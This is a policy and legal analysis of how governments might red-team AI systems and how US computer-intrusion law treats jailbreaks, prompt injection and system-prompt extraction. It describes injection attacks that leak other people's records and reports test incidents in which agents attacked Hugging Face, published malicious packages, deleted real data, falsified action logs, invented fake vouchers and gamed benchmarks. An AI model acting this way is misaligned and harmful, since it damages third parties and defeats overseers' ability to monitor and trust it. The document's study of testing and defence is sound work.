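Opponents can fairly object to the cost and delay. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), a new supplier's first government contracting cycle can last twice as long as a startup's funding cycle. A mandatory test would lengthen the wait, which would hurt small companies most. An agency could reduce the cost and delay by testing only the bidder it is about to choose and by reusing other agencies' results. Reuse works best for the model itself, because many agencies buy the same few models, and less well for the model's connections to other systems. Reuse also requires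 agencies to keep usable records. The Wilson Center cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

A passed test can also make officials overconfident. MITRE warns that red teaming does not make a system generically "safe", only "safer" in the areas the testers examined. In CAISI's experiment on hijacking agents, for example, the agent looked fairly secure until people invented new attacks for it. A pass also becomes less informative when the vendor changes the model. The best response is to make every result specific. A report can name the version, list the types of attack, state how long the testers spent and expire after a major update. Officials can also be overconfident about a system that has not been tested, and they have less evidence to judge it by.

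In an October 2026 letter, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). They also asked agencies to test more rigorously whether models can evade sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. The letter isn't binding, but it shows that mandatory testing has support in both parties.

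### Government teams and shared laboratories

Federal testers can get deeper access than most outsiders. CAISI says its current work includes manual and automated red teaming of agents. Other federal bodies are building facilities that many users can share. In April 2026 the Department of Energy (DOE) and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed, which helps utilities and technology suppliers assess the security and reliability of AI models used in the energy sector (DOE, 2026). *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that NIST would grade models in selected areas using exclusive data. Exclusive data make it harder to tune a model to the test.

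The Federation of American Scientists proposes assigning the Pentagon's AI red teaming to the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a unit under the department's chief digital and AI officer. The proposal would add $10 million to a $10 million testing and research budget, partly to recruit technical staff. That money would pay for a wider benchmarking programme as well as red teaming.

Recruitment may be the harder problem. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a Center for a New American Security commentary on the White House's AI Action Plan, Michael Depp writes that private companies will usually outbid the government for the best AI specialists. The plan partly addressed this with an exchange that lends specialists from one agency to another. More than a year later, Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reported similar problems in the government's newest AI security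 project, in which the cybersecurity agency CISA had no visible part. Shared laboratories have a good argument in their favor, since a shared team needs fewer experts than separate teams in every agency, but the government would still have to recruit those experts.

Even a good team may find flaws that nobody acts on. The Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use CAISI's evaluations when they buy systems or protect critical infrastructure. Unless a contract or rule attaches consequences to the findings, the developer decides whether to fix a flaw in its model, and the agency decides whether to keep using the product.

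Officials could also use test results for political ends. The Wilson Center reports that the government imposed its June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models after Anthropic's partners had flagged ways to jailbreak them. The concern may have been genuine, but other developers could conclude that reporting a flaw candidly puts their product at risk. The AI Action Plan also recommended that agencies buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias", which Caleb Withers notes in the CNAS commentary "can be in the eye of the beholder". An official who disliked a company could cite a few bad answers as grounds for excluding it.

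The best protection against misuse of test results is to publish the criteria and possible consequences before testing begins, and to keep the testers separate from the officials who impose penalties. The vendor should also see the evidence and have a chance to answer it. These steps would make misuse easier to spot, but they would not stop a determined administration.

### Paying outsiders

The government can pay outsiders through grants, contracts or prizes. AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and CAISI, is close to a grant programme. It gives university researchers access to frontier models and large amounts of computing power, and one of its three subjects is adversarial robustness, or resistance to attack. DARPA drew the research problems partly from a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence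 and intelligence agencies. The programme may produce better ways to test and defend models, but it does not assign anyone to attack a particular agency's chatbot.

A bill from Senator Maggie Hassan, S. 3336, would use prizes instead. According to Congress.wiki, a site that tracks legislation, it would have the Department of Homeland Security run competitions on the adversarial robustness and interpretability (the study of how models reach their outputs) of AI systems in commercial or otherwise wide use. The bill would authorize $10 million for fiscal years 2026 to 2030 and require the first competitions within 270 days of enactment. It had made no recorded progress since Hassan introduced it on December 3, 2025.

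To test a particular system, an agency would more likely choose between a contract and a bug bounty. A bounty costs little when testers find little, and it attracts people an agency would never think to hire. But it pays only for flaws found, so testers tend to look for ones they can find quickly and have no reason to record failed attacks. A contractor can work through an agreed list of attacks and report on all of them. An agency needs that record when deciding whether to launch a chatbot, but may get more from a bounty after launch. Agencies can draw some guidance from the Pentagon's long experience with bounties for ordinary software.

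Paid testers may hesitate to offend whoever hires them, and unpaid testers can feel similar pressure. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined a serious security incident, although it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. METR stood by its conclusions, but disclosed that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction.

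Federal funding would make testers less financially dependent on developers, but it would not give them access to the models unless the government also required that access in its contracts with vendors. It could also make testers dependent on an agency that doesn't want them to report that its chatbot leaks data. A separate office could choose and pay the testers, so that the agency whose chatbot they test doesn't control their next contract.

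### Open exercises and what crowds find

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a more public form of testing, "an AI hackathon initiative" coordinated by the Pentagon, the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, CAISI, NSF and academic partners. Participants from American universities would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control over their use and security flaws. The plan did not specify which systems they would test, who would pay or who would fix the flaws.

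It is unclear whether the plan's hackathon ever took place. As of August 27, 2026, the Wilson Center could not publicly verify the status of 33 of the plan's 103 recommendations, and its written review does not mention the hackathon. A federal hackathon, *AI in Action*, did run in March 2026, but its organizers asked teams to build AI tools for agencies, not to attack existing ones. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) describes British events where government departments appear to have used frontier models to look for flaws in other software, so the total of more than 400 is a poor guide to what an AI red teaming exercise would find.

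Better evidence comes from two competitions run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Between March 8 and April 6, 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked AI agents in a contest hosted by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Successful attacks led to unauthorized data access and illegal financial transactions. In one attack, a hidden instruction caused an agent to retrieve another patient's medical record, much as the researcher's document caused the benefits chatbot to return a stranger's file. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. About 62,000 of those attempts succeeded, or roughly one in 29. The organizers awarded $171,800 in prizes, which is less than $3 per successful attack, excluding the cost of staff, software and running the models.

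The later contest added a requirement that competitors hide the attack from the agent's user while hijacking the agent through prompt injection. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reported more than 272,000 attacks by 464 people on 13 frontier models, with at least one attack succeeding against each model. The research paper from the contest (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from CAISI, AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so the developers evidently saw some use in the contest.

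These results support the claim that insiders had not removed every flaw before outsiders attacked. They don't establish the stronger claim, often made by supporters of open exercises, that outsiders find flaws insiders miss. The totals don't show how many distinct flaws the crowd found or how many of them developers already knew about. A company may, for example, release a model with a known weakness to prompt injection because no complete fix exists. A proper comparison would involve giving an internal team and an outside crowd the same system and amount of time, then counting the serious flaws that only the crowd found.

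CAISI's discovery of two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent is better evidence for the stronger claim, but its testers had a working relationship with OpenAI that crowd participants don't have. Contest success rates also don't predict how often a real attack on an agency would work, because competitors could fail hundreds of times without penalty, while an operator might notice a real attacker. Developers have also released newer models since then.

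Large exercises also produce thousands of working attacks that could leak. A leak matters more for AI than for most software, because a jailbreak may work on several models and the developer may have no quick fix. Organizers can reduce the risk by publishing only totals and general descriptions while developers work on a fix, and keeping the exact prompts private until then. Criminals can also experiment on public models, so secrecy won't keep every technique from them. Secrecy helps more when the findings concern one agency's network, which outsiders may not be able to study freely.

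### Standards and a market for testing

The cheapest option for taxpayers would be for NIST to set standards and for vendors to test their own products or hire someone to do it. Agencies could compare the results and refuse to buy weak products. Supporters can point out that private testers may adapt faster than a federal office, and that vendors have a commercial reason to fix flaws that customers can see.

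Companies already supply some tests for government use. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But a vendor could shape such tests to suit its own interests. Scale has worked with the Pentagon on testing AI models since 2024, and is also developing AI tools for two military commands with the Pentagon and other companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This gives Scale a reason to favour tests that its own products pass, though it is not evidence that Scale has skewed a test. Excluding such companies would deprive the government of much of the available expertise, so it may do better to make them disclose their interests and bar them from grading their own products.

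Vendors could also shop around for a lenient tester, or keep using a standard test after attackers have changed their methods. DARPA warns that fixed benchmarks do not credibly predict how agents will perform in real use, partly because a capable agent can learn that it is being tested and game the result. The government could counter these problems by choosing the testers itself, or by keeping some test data secret and changing it often. Either measure would move the market back towards the public testing it was supposed to replace.

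### When models under test attacked outsiders

In the summer of 2026, some tests of AI models themselves caused harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorized action against real people or systems during cybersecurity evaluations. These evaluations measured the models' hacking skills with some of the usual safeguards reduced or turned off. Testing whether a chatbot gives bad answers is much less dangerous, but testing an agent with access to a government agency's network could carry some of the same risks.

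The largest incident began on July 8, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a hacking evaluation. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, began communicating through a shared software repository. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had received impossible tasks by mistake. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scoring system worked. The agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and succeeded in small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

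On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described break-ins at three organizations. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. All four happened in test environments built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Another mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic first regarded the incidents mainly as operational failures, but after further study it concluded that the models had also reasoned badly, by discounting evidence that they were on the real internet, and had acted recklessly.

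Britain's AISI, a government tester, also had trouble. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in late July, 10 of which included actions outside the permitted scope. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer rejected the change. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It stopped the tests within an hour of a security alert, but the unauthorized activity had begun three days earlier.

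A developer, a developer's contractor and a government body all made mistakes in their tests, so none of these arrangements is safe in itself. Their mistakes were different, so an agency that copied only one organization's fixes could remain exposed to the other two problems.

Isolating a model during testing requires several layers of protection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside partners that test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default and check the block before every evaluation. Testers should also have the model look for ways out of the sandbox under close human supervision, and confirm that the task has a legitimate solution. The instructions must limit what the model may do, and a live monitor should end the run if the model exceeds those limits. An agency would need to treat any service connected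 to the test, such as a shared software repository, as a possible way out.

To protect live data, an agency could begin testing on a copy of the benefits system filled with invented applicants, so that an agent could not delete a real claim or show a tester a real person's file. But the copy may not reproduce the permission error that let the benefits chatbot return another applicant's record. The agency may therefore still need a short test on the live system, using invented records added for the purpose, with an observer who can stop the test immediately.

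Liability is harder to settle once an agent reaches someone else's computer, because the agency can give permission only for its own systems. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thinks the CFAA and state computer trespass laws may be relevant to parts of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. In AISI's case, the firm thinks the most immediate legal problem may be a breach of a platform's terms. Contracts for agency testing should specify who pays for damage, who notifies the victims and who can halt the test. Lowenstein Sandler also advises companies to consider keeping logs that an agent cannot alter, since AISI's agent edited its public posts after someone challenged them.

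Investigating a serious incident may require separate terms and funding. METR has called for independent researchers to get deep access after such incidents, and according to The Decoder, it accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Before testing begins, an agency could require its vendor to cooperate with any investigation and could decide who would pay for it.

The table compares how each option would usually work. An agency could change many of these terms by contract.

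| Option | Who tests, and what | Access | Who pays | Who sees the results | Who must fix flaws | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required test before purchase | Independent testers, on high-risk systems that agencies buy or use | Set by the purchase contract | Agency or vendor; MITRE leaves this open | Agencies, and the public where appropriate | Vendor, if the contract requires it | Cost, delay and false assurance |
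| Government teams and laboratories | Federal staff, on agency systems and frontier models | Often deep, sometimes with classified information | Taxpayers | Officials and usually the developer; the public sometimes | Developer or agency, but often with no binding duty | Recruitment and political use |
| Paid outsiders | Universities, companies or bounty hunters, on systems the programme covers | From public access to special access under contract | Taxpayers | The funder and system owner; publication depends on the terms | System owner, if the terms require it | Dependence on the funder or developer |
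| Open exercises | Members of the public or invited groups, on models or simulated systems | Usually prompts and answers only | Government or company sponsors | Organizers and developers; the public usually gets a summary | Nobody, unless the sponsors agree in advance | Leaks and results that are hard to interpret |
| Standards and a market | Vendors or companies they hire, on products for sale | Chosen by the vendor | Vendor, then customers through prices | Vendor, and the agency if it asks | Vendor, if customers insist | Lenient testers and outdated tests |

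## Computer intrusion law: when testing a model becomes unauthorized access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no exception for research, as *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) points out. Congress passed it in 1986 to punish people who break into computers. Whether it applies to a tester depends mostly on "authorization", which the statute doesn't define. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in 2021, and a researcher who only gets a model to produce output it should refuse now has a strong defence. Her defence is weaker if her prompts bring up other people's data, or if she uses the system again after the operator has told her to stop.

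### What the act forbids

The act protects almost every computer connected to the internet, because its definition of a "protected computer" includes any machine used in or affecting interstate commerce or communication. This covers the computers that run commercial chatbots. It also covers a researcher's own laptop running an open model, but she can authorize her own access to it.

A person accesses a computer *without authorization* if she has no permission to use it at all, for example if she logs in with a stolen password. She *exceeds authorized access* if she may use the computer but obtains or alters information in it that she is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". The broadest offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030(a)(2), covers anyone who intentionally does either and thereby obtains information. Reading the information on a screen is enough, even if she never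 copies it. A first offence is usually a misdemeanor with a maximum of one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if she acted for financial gain, meant to further another crime or civil wrong, or obtained information worth more than $5,000.

Other parts of the act deal with damage, which means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A jailbreak that produces a racist joke causes no damage in this sense, since the model works as before for the next user, but a prompt that makes an agent delete files does. Under one of these provisions, it is an offence to knowingly transmit "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally cause damage without authorization. The offence does not require unauthorized access, so a tester with a valid account could commit it.

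Private parties can also sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists a loss of at least $5,000 within one year among the elements of a civil claim. The loss can include the reasonable cost of investigating the incident and restoring systems, so a few days of work by outside consultants could be enough. However, the Supreme Court remarked in its 2021 decision that the act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms such as corrupted files. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* reports that some courts have relied on side remarks in that decision to cut off civil claims. A company would struggle to claim embarrassment over a published jailbreak as a loss.

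### Van Buren and its gates

Before 2021, many courts read "exceeds authorized access" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to cover any use of a computer that its owner had forbidden. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) says the act became a "super-charged civil tort claim" against people who broke a website's terms of service. On that reading, nearly every jailbreak of a commercial model would have been a potential federal offence, because usage policies forbid jailbreaking.

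*Van Buren v. United States* ended that reading. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a law enforcement database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction by six votes to three, holding that a person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases, and not by using permitted parts for a bad purpose. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". Because Van Buren was entitled to use the database, his motive for the search did not matter under this statute.

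In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether a contract or policy can close one too. If a contract can, a developer might argue that its ban on jailbreaks closes part of the model to anyone attempting one. That argument fits badly with the rest of the opinion, in which the Court worried that the government's reading would criminalize ordinary computer use, such as an employee reading the news on a work computer against her employer's policy. But lower courts could still accept the argument.

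### Public data and broken terms

A year later, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied the gate test to public web pages in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. The analytics company hiQ copied LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view without logging in, and continued after LinkedIn sent a letter demanding that it stop. The court concluded at a preliminary stage that hiQ was probably not acting "without authorization", because a public page has no gate.

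Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that, despite this victory, hiQ was found to have breached LinkedIn's user agreement when the case returned to the trial court, because it had scraped the site and used fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction.

AI testers can use only part of hiQ's defence. Longpre and colleagues observe that people generally need an account to use the leading models, unlike a search engine. A login page is the standard example of a gate, even when anyone with an email address can get an account. A tester with a valid account has passed through it lawfully, so she relies on *Van Buren*. *hiQ* is relevant mainly when the chatbot can be used without logging in.

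The facts of *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) are closer to AI testing, specifically to testing a chatbot for bias. Academic researchers wanted to create fictitious accounts on job websites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated. This would have broken the sites' terms, so the researchers asked a federal court in Washington to rule on the CFAA before they began. The judge ruled that the plan would not be a crime under the act. Other judges don't have to follow a trial court's ruling, but this one anticipated *Van Buren*.

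Making breaches of terms of service a crime would achieve little. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), written while *Van Buren* was pending, argues that average users don't read the terms and that a clause in a policy is unlikely to deter a sophisticated attacker. Companies that suffer a loss already have other legal claims. Criminal liability is most likely to deter careful researchers whose universities have lawyers.

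### Whether a refusal is a closed gate

An ordinary file server decides whether to open a file by checking who is asking. A model's refusal depends instead on what the request says and how the user phrases it, so someone who is refused can reword the question and get an answer a minute later. The model generates that answer from the same trained parameters it uses to answer everyone else, rather than retrieving it from a restricted file.

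*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* argues that bypassing a filter "sounds like misuse, not obtaining access to a new area". It considers the opposing argument that a jailbreak lets the user reach a part of the model that was unavailable while the model refused, such as a part that would help with a cyberattack. But nobody can point to such a part as a distinct place in the computer with its own permissions. The paper's argument is strongest when the user lawfully holds a downloaded copy of the model. It is weaker for a hosted model, because the user is operating someone else's machine, even though she has permission to send it prompts.

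An article in Lawfare takes the other side and compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack on websites. Many sites pass what a visitor types into a search box to a database. If a site doesn't guard against it, a visitor can type database commands instead of a search term, and the database will run them and return restricted records. Lawyers generally regard this as illegal access, even though the visitor was allowed to use the box. The legal scholar Orin Kerr, also quoted in Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions*, calls such attacks "unauthorized and illegal". The Lawfare article argues that a crafted prompt also makes a system do what its code normally restricts, and that a person who gets forbidden content out of a model has obtained information.

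The comparison is convincing when a prompt retrieves stored data that belongs to somebody else. The attacker has then bypassed a restriction on who may see a record, and it should not matter much that she used English instead of database commands. The comparison is much less convincing for a jailbreak that yields a bomb recipe, which may be dangerous but was never a record that only some users could open. The better reading of *Van Buren* would therefore separate the two cases by what the prompt gave access to. This distinction roughly follows the one between security flaws and trustworthiness flaws, but no court has adopted it. Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney's *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* also examines different types of prompt injection separately under the act.

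A system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator gives a model before each conversation, falls between these cases. It is stored text that the operator usually wants kept secret, but the operator's own software places it in the same conversation as the user's messages, and often its only protection is a sentence telling the model not to reveal it. A lawyer for the operator would call that sentence a gate, while a lawyer for the tester would say that the operator gave the text to a system built to converse and merely instructed it not to repeat the text.

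In prompt injection through a third party's material, an attacker might hide instructions in a web page so that an employee's AI assistant reads the page and emails a confidential file to the attacker. The attacker never logs in to the employee's computer, and the employee and the assistant both have permission to open the file. According to the Cornell article, a strict reading of *Van Buren* leaves a gap because the attack succeeds without anyone exceeding their access. A court that found this absurd could treat the assistant as the attacker's instrument. Prosecutors could also try wire fraud, or the damage offence if the assistant deleted or altered something. Researchers can't rely on the gap, since a judge facing a real theft would have strong reason to close it.

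### OpenEvidence and its competitors

The nearest thing to a test case began in February 2025, when OpenEvidence, which runs an AI system that answers doctors' medical questions, sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, in federal court in Massachusetts. The complaint by OpenEvidence (2025) accused Pathway of "executing dozens of 'prompt injection' attacks" to make the system reveal proprietary information about how it works, and relied on both trade secret law and the CFAA. Pathway also allegedly impersonated a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida, to get around a restriction on non-medical users, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025).

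Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing, among other things, that the CFAA does not apply to public websites and that OpenEvidence had not shown that Pathway obtained "computer information". The case ended before the court ruled on those arguments. Another competitor, Doximity, bought Pathway, and in October 2025 OpenEvidence dropped the suit without prejudice, so it could bring the claims again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reported that OpenEvidence planned to pursue the allegations in a separate case against Doximity. On October 31 OpenEvidence told the court it had settled a third suit, against Veracity Health.

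The Doximity case, filed in June 2025, also includes a CFAA claim. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* reports the allegation that Doximity's engineers posed as doctors to get the system to reveal proprietary code. Doximity asked the court to dismiss the case, accusing OpenEvidence of trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition". The coverage collected under Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* runs to late November 2025 and includes no ruling on whether the prompts violated the act.

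Even a decision for OpenEvidence might clarify little about red teaming. The company alleges that its opponents, who were rivals, lied about their identities to gain access. A court could decide that someone who obtains an account with a doctor's stolen identity has no authorization from the start, without ruling on the prompts. A researcher who signs up under her own name would be in a different position. Still, the suits show that a company can cite both prompt injection and the CFAA in a complaint and keep a defendant in court for months, which would be a serious problem for a doctoral student without money for lawyers.

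### AI agents and revoked permission

A computer system's owner can revoke permission to access it. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), users had allowed a company, Power, to act through their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP addresses, but Power got around the block. The Ninth Circuit held that Power's access after the letter was without authorization, despite the users' consent. It also said that a breach of Facebook's terms alone would not have been enough.

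Amazon tried to apply this rule to an AI agent. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity it did not allow this, and Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself. According to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Amazon then blocked the browser's digital fingerprint, and Perplexity released an update that evaded the block. Amazon sued in November 2025. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems. She relied on *Power Ventures* and found "strong evidence" of a CFAA violation, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

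In its *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute, the ACLU urged the Ninth Circuit to reverse the ruling and warned that a broad reading of the CFAA would chill journalism and research. If a website's objection could override its users' permission, a company might be able to stop an unwelcome audit by sending the auditor a letter.

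On August 4 the Ninth Circuit lifted the order, but on a different ground. The act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court held that the assistant, "however advanced", is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received navigation instructions back. But only the user's browser communicated with Amazon, so the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, because they feared that Amazon's theory could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

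This reasoning protects the maker of a tool better than the person who uses it. Many red teamers run programs that generate and send thousands of hostile prompts. If such a program is only a tool, the person who starts it accesses the target, and she can't blame the software for going through a gate. In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), law professor Eric Goldman asks where the decision leaves Perplexity's users and whether Amazon could bring claims against them instead.

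Because the court found no access by Perplexity, it did not need to decide whether Amazon had effectively withdrawn permission, which is the issue that matters most to a banned researcher. The law firm ZwillGen adds that the court did not decide whether Amazon had shown the required $5,000 loss. *Power Ventures* remains good law in the Ninth Circuit, and a different technical design could produce a different result.

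Amazon asked for a rehearing by the full court, but on September 10 the court left the August decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the trial court on September 21. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law, and that it accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Operators who lose on the CFAA, as LinkedIn did, seem to turn to their terms of service.

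### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy covers only people who access a computer solely to test for or correct security flaws and who take care to avoid harm. Prosecutors must consult the Department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the act.

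Less well known parts of the policy may help AI testers more. The Department will not charge anyone with exceeding authorized access unless the computer is divided into areas "in a computational sense", meaning through code or configuration and not through contracts or terms of service. A usage policy that bans jailbreaks does not create such a division. For federal prosecutions, this largely answers the question the Supreme Court left open in its footnote. The Department's policy doesn't settle whether telling a model to keep a secret counts as configuration, since its drafters were thinking of files, folders and user accounts.

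The Department is stricter about revoked permission. Once an owner has expressly withdrawn a person's authorization, for example in an unambiguous written demand that the person received and understood, the Department treats any later access by that person as unauthorized. The person could still seek protection as a good-faith researcher, but would have to show that they returned solely to test for a security flaw.

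The policy does not affect civil suits or state charges. It is internal guidance, so a defendant cannot enforce it in court. A new attorney general could withdraw it without asking Congress, and a researcher might then face charges for work she did while it was in force, because the statute itself had not changed. The limitation period for most federal crimes is five years, longer than a presidential term.

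The good-faith provision covers only testing for security flaws, so it includes a tester who looks for leaked records but not one who looks for racist answers. The tester looking for racist answers is much less likely to have broken the act, and mostly needs protection in case a court accepts the Lawfare article's view that forbidden output is unauthorized access. If that happened, the person doing the milder test would have the weaker protection.

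### Section 4 of the executive order and the Senate proposals

More recent federal initiatives have emphasized punishment. Section 4 of Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, directs the attorney general to prioritize enforcing the CFAA and identity fraud and wire fraud laws against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without ...". It specifically includes people who use AI agents to take data unlawfully for a later criminal or unlawful purpose.

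The order cannot create new crimes and doesn't withdraw the 2022 policy, and the word "illegally" limits section 4 to conduct that a statute already forbids. But the section has no exception for good-faith research, and it applies to a common red-teaming method, having one model write attacks against another. If a researcher's automated attack strayed into someone's files, the 2022 policy would direct prosecutors not to charge her, while the order would make cases like hers a priority. A sensible prosecutor would follow the 2022 policy because it is more specific, though the Department could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to clarify this.

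Senators went further in autumn 2026, with a bipartisan push to impose civil and criminal liability on both the makers and the users of advanced models for misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents. The push followed incidents that summer in which models under test broke into outside systems. Those incidents exposed a weakness in the CFAA, which requires intent. Alston & Bird (2026) considers it clear that a person who knowingly exploited an unknown flaw to enter another organization's systems would commit a crime, but finds the question more complex when an autonomous agent does it. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether the company behind the agent could be liable even though no human told it to break in.

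Making developers liable for the damage their models do could help independent researchers, because it would give developers a reason to welcome early warnings. It could also make developers more anxious about how outsiders use their models, and quicker to ban those users. Liability for users is a greater worry, because developers consider a jailbreak deliberate misuse, and a law that punished misuse regardless of harm or purpose could apply to researchers trying to prevent it. Congress could avoid this by limiting liability to people who cause or intend harm, or by adding an exception for good-faith research.

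### State law and private communications

Every state has its own computer crime law, and many are at least as broad as the CFAA. McCarthy describes California's as broader, although in the Perplexity case the Ninth Circuit applied the same reasoning to both laws. California also lets victims sue without meeting a $5,000 threshold. *Van Buren* interpreted only the CFAA, so state courts can read words such as "without permission" more broadly.

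In October 2021 a newspaper reporter noticed that a Missouri state education website included teachers' Social Security numbers in the code of its public pages, which any browser can display. He warned the state and held the story until officials had removed the data. Governor Mike Parson still called him a hacker and referred the matter for prosecution. Four months later, the county prosecutor declined to bring charges. The federal policy did not exist then, and it would not have stopped a state case.

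Two federal communications privacy laws may apply when an AI system handles people's messages. The Wiretap Act forbids intercepting other people's communications in transit but allows a participant to record her own, so a tester can generally log her conversation with a chatbot. Some states require every participant's consent, and it is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as one. The Stored Communications Act forbids unauthorized access to messages held by a communications service, and would be relevant if a prompt injection attack made an assistant hand over a stranger's email. The Justice Department's 2022 policy covers charges under the CFAA and does not mention researchers' legal exposure under these two laws.

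### The benefits chatbot

In step (a), the researcher sends jailbreak prompts to the benefits chatbot from a valid account. She uses only the chat window that the agency opened to her, and no other user loses anything. Under *Van Buren*, her access is authorized even though she breaches the terms. The 2022 policy's good-faith provision may not cover her, because she is looking for trustworthiness flaws, but the policy's rule on computational barriers should still protect her from a federal charge of exceeding authorized access. If the agency spent more than $5,000 investigating her prompts, that loss alone would not give it a CFAA claim, because a plaintiff must also show a violation.

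Step (b) is much riskier. She uploads a document with hidden instructions, and the chatbot returns another applicant's record. The record belongs to an identifiable person, the agency plainly did not mean her to see it, and the act specifically covers information from federal agencies. The comparison with SQL injection fits well here. Her best defence depends on how the contractor built the system. If the database checked each user's identity and her instructions defeated the check, she went through a closed gate. If the chatbot could read every applicant's file and had only been told to be careful, she can argue that no gate existed.

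Her intentions also matter, because the act requires intentional access. A researcher who expected a harmless test message but got a stranger's file is easier to defend than one who asked for the file. If she stopped at once, kept no copy and reported the flaw, she would probably meet the terms of the 2022 policy. She could have strengthened her case by writing the planted instructions to target a consenting colleague's record. The agency or the contractor could still sue, citing the cost of tracing the leak and notifying the applicant, and a state prosecutor could reach an independent view.

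In step (c), she opens a second account after a ban on the first. This reveals no flaw, but it could turn an otherwise defensible project into unauthorized access. Much depends on what the agency told her. An automated notice that an account has been suspended may not amount to banning the person, particularly if the sign-up page remains open to everyone. Her case would be much closer to *Power Ventures* if the agency wrote to her by name and told her to stay off the system, and closer still if she used a false name to get back in. *Sandvig* would help her argue that creating a fictitious account is not itself a crime, but the researchers in that case had not been told to leave.

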